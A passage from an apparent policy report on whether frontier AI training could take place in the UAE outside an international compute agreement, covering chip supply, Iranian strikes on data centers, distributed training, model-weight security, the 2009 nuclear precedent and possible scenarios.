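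Buying Huawei chips could also end the supply of American ones. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world might violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission. It would make little sense for G42 to risk its place on the approved list, and with it OpenAI's tenancy and the Microsoft systems it now relies on, for a few thousand old chips.

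A Microsoft executive told the CSIS team that American cloud systems would soon "lock" the UAE in, because moving to Huawei's would be too difficult. CSIS doubts this. Anthropic already runs its models on several kinds of chips and clouds, and a company with G42's money could hire people to do the same. The shortage of Chinese chips is the bigger obstacle to switching, but it could ease within a few years as Chinese factories expand.

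An international agreement would change China's role more than better chips would. If China and the UAE both stayed outside it, China might spare some hardware for the UAE or send a Chinese developer to use the chips already there. If China joined, Huawei would presumably have to stop supplying non-parties, just as Nvidia would. The UAE's good relations with China and the United States would then do little to help it get chips from either.

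Even Huawei's small offer would matter under a strict treaty. Three thousand Ascend 910Bs, each capable of roughly 3.2×10^14 operations per second and running at 35 percent utilization, would pass the limit of 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft in about five weeks.

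## Can the data centers and the models in them be protected?

The UAE can reduce the risk from air attack but not remove it. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the country in March 2026, and Amazon has since given up on recovering some of the data. Emirati officials now plan to disperse and harden most of the AI campus. Dispersal need not slow training much if good fiber links join the sites. But Stargate UAE, the only part under construction, is staying where it is, and Iran has named it as a target. Hardened buildings and air defenses also don't prevent the theft of model weights.

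### What happened to Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Within days, drones had "directly struck" two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and a strike nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires did more damage. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

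Cloud companies prepare for fires and power cuts by dividing a region into availability zones, each with its own buildings, power and network. AWS has three zones in the UAE. A customer who keeps copies in two of them can continue operating if one fails. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that this protection failed because attacks damaged several sites at once.

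Repairs have been slow. On April 30, during a ceasefire, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected recovery to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In mid-September it told customers that it could not restore data they had stored only in one of the three UAE zones or only in Bahrain. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what even AWS's multi-zone services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). By then, most customers had restarted in other regions from backups. AWS says it is replacing the damaged equipment but has not said when its services will be back.

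A training run would lose less data than some of Amazon's customers did if the developer kept its regular backups of the model abroad. Each backup of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 14 terabytes, which a dedicated 100-gigabit-per-second line could send in about 20 minutes.

That helps OpenAI, which can resume on other machines. A developer training in Abu Dhabi outside an agreement might have no other machines, and few countries in the agreement would store its backups. AWS had not fully repaired ordinary cloud sites in the UAE after more than six months, and the longest training runs last about nine months. One well-placed hit could therefore set such a developer back by most of the length of a run, even if it lost no data.

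### Is Stargate UAE a target?

In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that sites in the region linked to 18 American technology companies were legitimate targets, according to ifeng's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). The companies included Microsoft and two partners in Stargate UAE, Oracle and Cisco. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE in a video that had the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and included a map of what they claimed was the site.

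Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, The Straits Times reported. The location was supposedly not public, but Epoch AI had been following the construction in satellite images since 2025, so secrecy could not protect the site. It is about 250 kilometers from Iran's coast. The base brings American air defenses to the area, but it is also one of the places Iran has attacked.

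The war has not ended. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, but it collapsed within days (Associated Press, *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities*, Fortune, 2026). By July 12, the two sides were again exchanging heavy missile and drone attacks. Iran was targeting American facilities across the Gulf and said it had closed the Strait of Hormuz again (Holland, Hafezi and colleagues, *Iran expands attacks on Gulf states after US strikes*, 2026). Three days later, the United States reimposed its blockade of Iranian ports. In September, Iran proposed a faster version of the June deal, and Washington rejected it.

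Mediators were still seeking a deal between the United States and Iran in early December. On December 3, Vice President JD Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials at the White House to coordinate their messages to Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *JD Vance coordinates diplomatic outreach to Iran through Qatar, UAE*. Under a Qatari draft described by Xinhua, the United States would lift the blockade and release some Iranian assets, and Iran would let inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites and then reopen the strait. Neither side has accepted it. In recent months the UAE has also opened its own channel to the Revolutionary Guard's commander, Ahmad Vahidi, which may protect the data centers as much as another battery of interceptors would.

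In October, Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, listed cables, data centers and AI facilities as targets if heavy fighting resumed. In late November he told CNN that attacks on American-built data centers could cause a crisis worse than that of 1929. Stephen points out in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei offered no evidence that Iran could do so much damage, and that Gulf states have shown they can intercept missiles and drones. The prediction of a depression is far-fetched, since most American computing is in the United States, but stopping a training run in Abu Dhabi would require much less damage.

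Even a signed deal would only partly remove the risk of an Iranian attack. The site will operate for years, Iran will presumably keep some of its missiles and drones, and the last agreement lasted less than two weeks. Anyone planning a long training run at Al Dhafra has to allow for renewed fighting.

### The redesign

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans for the AI campus soon after the first attacks. Six people described the likely changes to Reuters in September. The project would become a network of data centers around the country, some of them underground, instead of one campus. Officials also plan to add interceptors against drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. They are considering putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those with military data, inside mountains.

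G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review. OpenAI said it was making good progress. These statements are consistent with the Reuters account, because two of the sources expected the first phase to continue at its present site with some added protection. Most of the redesign concerns the four gigawatts that G42 has not started. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to a decision, or how it would affect costs and dates.

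Thick concrete can stop a drone that carries tens of kilograms of explosive, but it may not stop a ballistic missile, which can carry ten times as much. Putting the chips underground protects against both. But the large fans or cooling towers that remove the chips' heat have to stay on the surface, along with the transformers and power lines. An attack on this equipment would stop the training run even if the chips were undamaged. Storing spare transformers and cooling units on site would shorten the interruption, and it may be one of the best precautions because large transformers can take years to arrive.

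The mountains are in the northern and northeastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Rock would protect a site well and make it harder to see from above. But both emirates are closer to Iran than Al Dhafra is, which leaves less time to intercept a missile, and most of Abu Dhabi's new power plants are far away.

Even if air defenses stop 95 percent of the drones Iran fires, five out of a hundred will get through, and Amazon's sites seem to have been hit by no more than that. Epoch AI estimates the first phase at $7.6 billion, so each of its two buildings will be worth about $3.8 billion with the chips inside. An Iranian attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, while the most advanced interceptors cost millions each. The UAE buys its long-range interceptors, such as the Patriot and THAAD systems, from the United States, and might find it hard to get more if it broke with Washington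 over an AI agreement.

### Can one model train at several sites?

Spreading the data centers across several sites protects the project as a whole. If G42 built five gigawatts as ten equal sites, losing one would remove a tenth of the computing. But a single large training run across the sites would then depend on the distance between them and the capacity of the cables connecting them.

Suppose G42 split 100,000 GB300s between two sites to train a model with a trillion parameters. Each site would keep a full copy of the model and process half of every batch of text. Before the next step, the sites would have to combine their corrections to the weights. At two bytes per parameter, each site would send the other two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. With batches of 60 million tokens and the same chip speed and utilization as before, one step would take:

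(6 × 10^12 × 6×10^7) ÷ (100,000 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 4 seconds

To keep up, the link would need to carry about 4 trillion bits per second in each direction. A single pair of modern optical fibers can carry more than 20 trillion. Many current models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which shortens the steps. If that fraction were a tenth, the link would need ten times the capacity, or about two pairs of fibers. Delay is a minor issue because the UAE is about 500 kilometers across, which light in a fiber covers in 2.5 milliseconds.

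Companies already train large models across multiple data centers. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several, and OpenAI has said it used more than one for GPT-4.5. In November 2025 Microsoft described a dedicated network connecting its new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,000 kilometers apart, so that they could work on the same training job. Epoch AI has outlined a ten-gigawatt training run spread over about two dozen American sites and judged it feasible without much extra time or money. Distances within the UAE are much shorter.

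The evidence for training over slow or unreliable links is weaker. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let groups of chips work separately for 500 steps before combining their results. This cut communication by a factor of about 500 and produced models as good as those from ordinary training, but the largest had only 400 million parameters. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. The machines spent 83 percent of the time computing, compared with 96 percent when all of them were in the United States. The run took about 6×10^22 operations, roughly one eight-thousandth of what Grok 4 needed, and nobody has published a frontier run that used this method.

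This gap matters in wartime because, in ordinary training, a cut cable or a dead substation at one site stops the chips at all ten until engineers regroup them. Cables came first on Rezaei's list of targets. Dispersal can make interruptions more frequent, since there are more places to hit, although each hit destroys less. A method like DiLoCo would let the remaining sites continue training. The alternative is to lay several cables along separate routes and have software ready that drops a lost site and resumes from the last saved state.

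The UAE would also lose some of the economies of scale of a single campus. Each site needs its own grid connection, cooling plant, spare parts, technicians and guards, and the UAE would have to divide a limited number of air defense batteries among the sites. These problems wouldn't prevent a frontier training run, but they would make it more expensive and increase the engineering skill it requires. Emirati laboratories are shorter of that skill than of money.

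All of Stargate UAE will probably stand on one site for the next two years. Until G42 builds elsewhere, one night of attacks could disable nearly all of the UAE's frontier-scale computing.

### Could someone steal the weights?

A model is much easier to steal than a data center. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy them in 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Running the stolen model requires only a few dozen chips. A country could therefore get a frontier model by theft without any of the hardware described so far, and the owner might never notice.

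The usual standard for security is the set of five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at the American research organization RAND. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop. The paper also lists 38 ways to attack a developer.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Their rough resources | Example in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
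| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for days, $1,000 | A bored student |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for weeks, $10,000 | A freelance criminal |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people for months, $1 million | A bribed technician |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | A hundred people for a year, $10 million | A foreign service that collects AI secrets widely |
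| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people for years, $1 billion | China going after one particular model |

The examples in the last column are illustrations and do not come from RAND. RAND considered SL5 out of reach with 2024 technology, and developers have not reached it at home either. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target it specifically. Much of the security problem is therefore the same in Ohio as in Abu Dhabi.

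The insider threat in Abu Dhabi differs because it includes the government, whose national security adviser chairs G42. G42's staff screening, access limits and logs are the right measures against a technician bribed by Beijing, but they protect much less against an order from the government, which could send someone into the data hall without bribing anyone.

Developers can encrypt model weights on disk and on the way to a chip, but the chip has to decrypt them to use them. Recent Nvidia chips have a confidential computing mode that is meant to hide a customer's data even from the machine's operator. In October 2025, however, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment, attached to a server's memory, to extract keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. They could then make Nvidia's protection appear to be on when it was off. The attack needs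 physical access to the server, which a host state can arrange.

In May 2024, before the campus existed, Microsoft's Brad Smith told Reuters that the G42 partnership might eventually involve moving model weights to the UAE. He described a "vault within a vault", a separate part of a data center with its own access controls, as one way to guard them. The US AI Diffusion Rule, since withdrawn, would have restricted exports of the weights of the largest closed models. Without it, the companies can largely decide for themselves whether to move weights to the UAE.

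Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly whether its newest weights may be stored in the UAE, or what security level it would require first. Some advanced weights must already be there, because Microsoft runs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on its chips in the country. Microsoft controls those data centers, which makes them safer than one run by G42. Once Stargate UAE opens, OpenAI will have to decide how much to trust a partner's data center, even if it uses the site only to answer users' requests.

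Training would put more at risk than inference does. The site would hold an unreleased model, the training code and perhaps the data, from which a rival could learn how to build the next model. But a training site is easier to guard against theft over the network. A site that serves users has to send out answers all day, and a thief can hide stolen weights in that traffic. A training site needs little outgoing traffic, so its operator can restrict it severely, although this wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. At one megabyte per second, the terabyte in the example would take more than 11 days to leak out, long enough for someone to notice.

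Protections against bombs and against theft also conflict, because every backup abroad and every additional site adds another copy of the weights to guard. Ten sites training one model would hold at least ten copies, and somebody tapping the cables between them could read the data if the operator had not encrypted it properly.

The security risk depends on who trains the model. An American developer that feared the Emirati state or Chinese spies could keep its best models at home and use Abu Dhabi for older ones. If the Emirati state trained its own model, it would no longer be one of the main threats. But countries inside an agreement would then have a strong reason to steal or sabotage the model. Those countries might include both the United States and China, the two states most able to mount an SL5 operation, and no Emirati company has shown that it could keep them out.

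### Do investors, insurers and developers still accept the location?

So far, most of the companies with large commitments in the UAE have kept them. Microsoft is still expanding there, OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi in November, and Amazon is rebuilding. The main reason is probably that computing capacity is scarce, and Haranas quotes one of Amazon's business partners on the shortage. The US government has also moved closer to the UAE, citing Emirati support in the war when it eased restrictions on chip exports in July.

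These are weaker signs of confidence than they look. Companies that have already spent billions in a country have reason to sound calm, and they can slow a project without announcing it. Amazon has advised customers in the affected regions to move their work elsewhere, and Oracle is reluctant to say where its new data centers will be. Daniel Benaim, a former American official quoted by The Straits Times, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had promoted themselves as safe havens. It would be stronger evidence if a large developer with no existing stake in the UAE chose to train there now, but there is no public example of this.

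Insurance against war is a less visible obstacle. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover or carry the risk themselves. Stephen expects attacks on AI projects to raise insurance costs, but no one has published a price for Stargate UAE. If the annual premium were 1 percent of Epoch AI's $37.9 billion construction estimate, it would be $379 million, more than half of what the site's electricity would cost. Lenders tend to insist on such cover. Abu Dhabi could do without it, since losing a $3.8 billion building would cost its three main funds about 0.2 percent of their assets.

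The UAE could pay to rebuild a data center destroyed in an attack, but it might not be able to replace the chips. While the United States allows sales, G42 can order more and wait for delivery. If an agreement cut off sales to non-parties, destroyed chips could not be replaced, so a state that planned to train on its last shipment would have a strong reason to install the chips underground before it started.

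## Would the UAE want to stay outside an agreement?

The UAE would probably join an agreement that the United States had joined, if the terms let it keep buying chips and running AI services. Most of its AI business depends on American companies, and it has made a similar trade before. In 2009 it gave up uranium enrichment in return for access to American nuclear technology, and it has kept that promise. But its record on sanctions and money laundering is weaker, and its AI minister opposes slowing AI down.

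### What would it gain?

The UAE's most obvious gain from staying outside an agreement would be rent from developers whose own governments restrict them. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, a full Stargate UAE would bring in about as much each year as ADIA's investments earn in two months.

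But most developers that can pay such prices are American, and if the United States joined the agreement, it could forbid them to train in the UAE. The remaining customers would be companies from other countries outside the agreement and new firms started by researchers who had left restricted companies. Abu Dhabi might have to finance those new firms itself. It could also lose OpenAI as a tenant. Scher and colleagues' draft requires parties to keep their AI chips in monitored facilities, so an American company could hardly keep using 100,000 chips in a country that admitted no inspectors.

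The UAE might gain more by delaying joining than by never joining. The parties to the agreement would worry about a compute haven and might offer a lot to get the UAE to sign. Its bargaining power would be greatest once it had a full cluster but had not yet signed. It could ask for a guaranteed supply of chips, access to the best models, or more air defense.

The UAE also wants its own AI industry. Abigael (2026), in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*, reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, sees a chance for the country to export intelligence instead of energy. Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026) reports that the government has promised to use AI agents in half of its operations within two years. The UAE would not need to train a frontier model for either plan, but it would need many chips for inference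 and permission to use the best models.

Emirati laboratories do train smaller models, so it matters to them where an agreement sets its limit on training computation. K2-V2, the largest of these models by computation, used a twentieth of Belfield's threshold but five times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Belfield's scheme would let these laboratories train larger models than they have so far, while Scher and colleagues' draft would forbid work they have already done.

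### What would it risk?

The UAE could lose its chip supply, American protection and some of its investments abroad if it refused to join. Protection is the most urgent of the three while Iran is still a threat. The UAE depends on American interceptors, and the list that lets it import AI chips also gives its armed forces easier access to other military goods. BIS could withdraw both of the list's benefits with one amendment.

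The UAE would also risk far more than it would earn, since other governments could freeze ADIA assets worth about 100 times a year's rent from the whole of Stargate UAE.

This calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the United States joins the agreement. If only European and Asian states signed, the UAE would lose little by staying out and would probably follow the United States. The second is that a frontier model is worth roughly what customers would pay to use it. Rulers who expected such a model to give them a decisive military or economic lead might accept heavy losses to get one, unless they also shared Scher and colleagues' fear that it could kill everyone.

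In public, the government does not talk as if it held either belief. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI since 2017, said in October 2026 that people greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do and dismissed doom scenarios, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan.

### What has the UAE promised on AI?

The UAE has signed several international statements on AI, none of which limits training. In November 2023 it joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration committed its signatories to little more than research and further talks.

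Two Emirati companies, G42 and TII, the maker of the Falcon models, joined a voluntary commitment by 16 companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to the UK government, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* shows that each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

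G42 published its framework on February 6, 2025, four days before that deadline (Aletihad, *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework*, 2025). It wrote the framework with SaferAI and METR, two nonprofits that assess AI risks. The framework covers dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it commits G42 to pause development of any model it cannot secure well enough. Finance Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's G42 unveils AI safety framework* reports that G42 promised annual external reviews, but its own executives lead the board that oversees the framework. TII was not among the twelve developers with published policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

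These promises have required little sacrifice so far, because no Emirati model has come close enough to the frontier to test them. G42 also favors releasing powerful models openly. In July 2026 it joined an alliance for open models started by Nvidia, and Xiao called such models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). An agreement that restricted the release of model weights would conflict with that policy.

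The UAE has been active and cooperative at the United Nations. The head of its telecom regulator co-chaired a UN-backed meeting in Geneva in 2025 and signed its summary, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). A year later, UAE minister Al Olama spoke at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and told the secretary-general that the UAE supported a global framework for cooperation. But in his speech he asked governments to focus less on regulation and individual models and more on AI's effects, and he wanted access to technology and infrastructure to come first, according to *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* (Combs, 2026).

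A ceiling on training would regulate a model before anyone has used it. Al Olama has objected to that approach for years. In May 2023 he called for a global coalition to police AI (The National, *UAE AI minister calls for global coalition to police artificial intelligence*, 2023). But by October he was saying "You can't govern AI. It is impossible", and arguing that governments could regulate only particular uses, such as self-driving cars (The National, *Big catastrophe looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*, 2023).

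The UAE's AI minister made his clearest statement on slowing AI in an October 2026 interview that Al Bayan reported. He said the UAE would not slow it down or ask companies to stop, but wanted them held accountable. Six days later he said the major powers had to agree on rules for AI in destructive weapons, according to The National's *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* (2026). No Emirati official appears to have publicly backed or rejected an American-Chinese deal on AI training.

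Al Olama's words are only a moderately reliable guide to what the UAE would do, because the president and Sheikh Tahnoun would make the decision. They have tended to side with Washington on AI. In June 2026 the UAE signed a joint statement at the Pax Silica summit, which the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* describes as supporting "pro-innovation policy". In November it joined the United States and eight other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration on preventing the misuse or unauthorized transfer of sensitive technology (Combs 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). If Washington came to favor a ceiling, the Emirati position could change quickly.

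### The nuclear agreement of 2009

The closest precedent for an AI agreement is the UAE's nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. American law requires such an agreement before American companies can export reactors or their main parts. The UAE wanted nuclear power because it expected to run short of gas for its power plants. The US government worried about enrichment, which can produce bomb material as well as reactor fuel, and about reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

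In April 2008 the UAE announced that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and would buy its nuclear fuel abroad. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States made this binding. *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, a 2010 Congressional Research Service report, describes two terms that no other American nuclear agreement contained at the time. One banned enrichment and reprocessing on Emirati soil. The other required the UAE to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors wider access, before the United States licensed any exports.

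If the UAE breaks the ban, the United States can end cooperation and demand its equipment and material back. The ban continues after the agreement ends for as long as any nuclear items supplied under the agreement remain in the country. In return, the United States promised the UAE equal treatment. If it gives another Middle Eastern state better terms, it must consult the UAE, on request, about matching them.

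The agreement took effect in December 2009. Within weeks the UAE chose South Korea's KEPCO to build the four reactors at Barakah, whose design includes American technology.

The bargain worked mainly because the UAE did not need the right to enrich uranium that it gave up. Four reactors are too few to justify an enrichment plant, and several countries sell fuel. The UAE gained a new source of power and the prestige of being the first Arab country to have it, which the researcher Nour Eid told DW had always mattered more than any military ambition. The ban was also easy to check, because enrichment requires a specialized plant and the UAE had already joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which provides for inspections.

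The UAE has kept its promise not to enrich uranium, despite one serious complaint. In 2015, after a deal with the major powers let Iran keep enriching, the Emirati ambassador reportedly told a senior congressman that his country no longer felt bound by the promise. Arab News' *UAE has 'right to enrich uranium'* reports that members of Congress questioned American officials about it. The UAE said its position had not formally changed.

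Saudi Arabia's July 2026 nuclear agreement with the United States includes a path to enriching uranium to 20 percent and does not require the Additional Protocol, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). If that agreement takes effect, the UAE can invoke the US promise of equal treatment. The clause quoted by the Congressional Research Service guarantees only consultations, although DW describes it as a right to renegotiate. The UAE does not appear to have publicly requested consultations.

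### Where the comparison with AI fails

In an AI version of this bargain, the UAE would give up large training runs, as it gave up uranium enrichment. It would still run data centers, the counterpart of its reactors, and would import trained models the way it imports reactor fuel.

| | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the UAE would give up | Enrichment, which it had never begun | Training on chips it is already receiving |
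| How inspectors could detect a breach | By finding an enrichment plant | By checking how a permitted data center uses its chips |
| What the supplier could take back | Fuel and equipment | Chips, but not copies of a finished model |
| Treaty underneath | Non-Proliferation Treaty | None |
| Order of the exchange | Promise first, then technology | Technology first, with no promise about training |

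The most damaging difference from the nuclear case may be that Washington has already given the UAE much of what it could have traded for a limit on training. In the nuclear field, "gold standard" refers to giving up enrichment. The UAE Embassy applies the phrase to the AI partnership, which it presents as a continuation of the country's nuclear record, but the published terms include no similar commitment. Washington still has some leverage, because G42 must apply to keep its place on the approved list if it has not become an American company by April 6, 2027, and BIS could attach a condition to its approval.

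A breach would also be quicker than building an enrichment plant, which takes years and so gives inspectors time to find the plant and governments time to respond. An operator whose cluster had a fast enough network could switch it from inference to training in a day, and the run might finish within months. Inspectors would therefore need continuous information about how the chips were being used.

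### Weaker compliance in other fields

The UAE has a poorer record of policing trade through its ports. Dubai was a base for the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear equipment to Iran and Libya, and Iranian buyers have long used companies there to evade sanctions. In February 2007 the US Commerce Department proposed a new category for countries that posed a high risk of diversion, which many observers took as a warning to the UAE. Six months later the UAE adopted a stronger export control law. By mid-2010 it had stopped several shipments to Iran and closed dozens of companies, but it had not issued the rules to implement the law or fully staffed the office to oversee it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

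The problem returned after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Free Russia Foundation, a group opposed to the Russian government, found in customs data that Emirati exports of electronic parts to Russia rose about sevenfold that year, to nearly $283 million. American officials visited the UAE repeatedly to ask for tighter controls.

In March 2022 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering, put the UAE on its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. A listing carries no fine, but it makes foreign banks more cautious. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that a listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The UAE raised fines, prosecuted more cases and helped more with foreign investigations, and the task force removed it from the list in February 2024. A few months later,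 the *Dubai Unlocked* investigation by a group of news organizations found sanctioned people and alleged criminals among the owners of property in Dubai. The reforms were enough to get the UAE off the list, but they did not drive out all the money they targeted.

The UAE also remains outside the four multilateral export control regimes. Membership is not a good measure of enforcement, since Russia belongs to some of them, but members share information about suspicious buyers and agree on what to control. The UAE has had to build its export control system largely by working with the United States.

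These failures mostly involved private traders and banks, of which Dubai has thousands. A frontier training run would take place in a few huge buildings under the national security adviser's authority. The trade record is therefore a reason to worry about small batches of chips disappearing through a free zone, but it is weaker evidence about a large run.

Libya is the more troubling case for an agreement on frontier training, because the accusation is against the state itself. United Nations experts reported in 2019 and 2021 that the UAE had broken the binding arms embargo on Libya. The UAE has denied such accusations. If the experts were right, its rulers were willing to break an international rule in secret when they thought a war was important enough.

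### Which terms would bring it in?

No government has offered the UAE such an agreement, so what follows is judgment. American membership would probably matter more to the UAE than any single clause. If the United States joined, the UAE would likely sign a moderate agreement within a year or two, after bargaining over what it would get in return.

The most persuasive offer would copy the nuclear one by guaranteeing chips for inference and access to the best foreign models, much as the UAE can rely on foreign reactor fuel. A ceiling near Belfield's 10^26 operations would not restrict Emirati laboratories. The UAE would also want Saudi Arabia to accept the same limits, and after this year's Saudi nuclear deal it would probably insist on more than a right to be consulted.

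Inspections would not necessarily keep the UAE out of an agreement. It has already proposed a system for verifying where American chips are and how they are used across Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). It would be more reluctant to let inspectors into the military data sites that officials are considering building inside mountains, so an agreement would need a way to measure computing there without revealing the data.

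Scher and colleagues' draft would be much harder for the UAE to accept. It would end most serious model development in the country, and its rules for small clusters would apply to universities and hospitals as well as G42. A system that let American and Chinese companies keep training under supervision but barred everyone else might offend the UAE even more, given Al Olama's insistence on access. In either case, the UAE would probably delay, ask for exemptions and keep taking chip deliveries for as long as Washington allowed.

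The UAE is more likely to sign an agreement and enforce it unevenly than to refuse outright. Regular outside reviews, like those behind the FATF grey list, could partly fix this if the results were published and banks and chip suppliers acted on them. Grey-listing worked on the UAE in under two years, but a similar process would be too slow to stop a training run already under way.

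## In which circumstances could frontier training take place there?

American companies could train frontier models in the UAE if the United States stayed out of an agreement or negotiated an exemption for their foreign sites. If the United States joined and the UAE did not, training there would require chips already in the country and an Emirati government willing to defy the United States, its main protector. Without a treaty, an American law would probably still bind a developer that moved its training to the UAE, but Congress would have to write the law carefully. Under a very strict treaty, Emirati laboratories could exceed the limit with a few racks of chips, and other governments might never notice.

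### Case 1: The United States joins and the UAE does not

A frontier run could take place in this case only if the UAE has a large cluster before deliveries stop, finds people to run it without the American operators, decides to use it, and finishes training before anyone intervenes.

Whether the UAE would have a large enough cluster depends on when an agreement takes effect. If one took effect now, Abu Dhabi would have little computing capacity, but by early 2028 it might have a full gigawatt.

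G42 probably owns the chips and could restart the site within months, but staffing is more doubtful because Washington could make recruitment harder. American export law already covers some of what Americans do abroad. For example, it limits the help they may give to foreign missile programs, though the July rule lifted some of these limits for the UAE, according to its Federal Register notice. In October 2022 BIS used similar powers to stop Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China, and within days several suppliers told their American staff to stop work at Chinese factories. A rule of this kind on large training runs could cover American citizens and permanent residents at G42, Core42 and the Emirati universities.

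The weakest premise is that the UAE would decide to go ahead, because it would probably sign a moderate agreement that Washington had joined. The more realistic danger is that it would train frontier models before signing. If its rulers bargained for a year or two, they would have time for several runs the size of Grok 4's, each lasting about 66 days on the first phase of Stargate UAE. They could do this without announcing that they refused to join. The parties could avoid this delay by settling the UAE's terms before the agreement took effect, while Abu Dhabi was still waiting for its next shipment of chips.

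### Case 2: Washington stays out or exempts its companies' foreign sites

The UAE would add to American capacity if Washington allowed its companies to train abroad and one of them chose Abu Dhabi for a frontier run.

There is good evidence that Washington would allow frontier training in the UAE. The July rule lets eight American companies bring in unlimited chips and does not distinguish between training and inference. The Trump administration does supervise developers, but in ways that do not depend on where they train. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release.

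An agreement could exempt foreign sites almost by accident. Under the Kyoto Protocol, countries counted the greenhouse gases released on their own territory, so when a factory moved abroad, its emissions no longer counted toward its home country's total. If an AI agreement counted computation the same way, an American developer could move a training run to Abu Dhabi and no party would have to count it.

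It is less clear that a developer would choose to train in Abu Dhabi. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about six times the computing power of the first phase of Stargate UAE and, unlike the Emirati site, is not under threat of bombing. OpenAI is more likely to use the Emirati site for answering users, running experiments and doing parts of reinforcement learning. A developer would have a stronger reason to train there if it could not get enough power at home, and the strongest reason if its American sites had reached a territorial ceiling.

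The UAE would make little difference if the United States stayed out of the agreement entirely, because most of the world's frontier training would continue on American soil. It could matter more if the United States joined with an exemption for foreign sites, since Abu Dhabi could then become one of the few places where American companies could legally exceed the limit.

### Case 3: American law restricts training and a developer tries to leave

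In this case, Congress restricts frontier training with no international agreement in place, and an American developer responds by moving its next training run to Abu Dhabi. The move would work only if the law were strict enough to be worth escaping, did not apply to training abroad, and let the developer move its model weights, code and staff there.

Congress has passed no such law, but members of both parties have proposed several. Hashim and colleagues compare three, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes another. Any bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

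| Proposal | Main power over a developer | Likely effect on a run in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model's development if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Could stop the run, if courts applied the order to training abroad |
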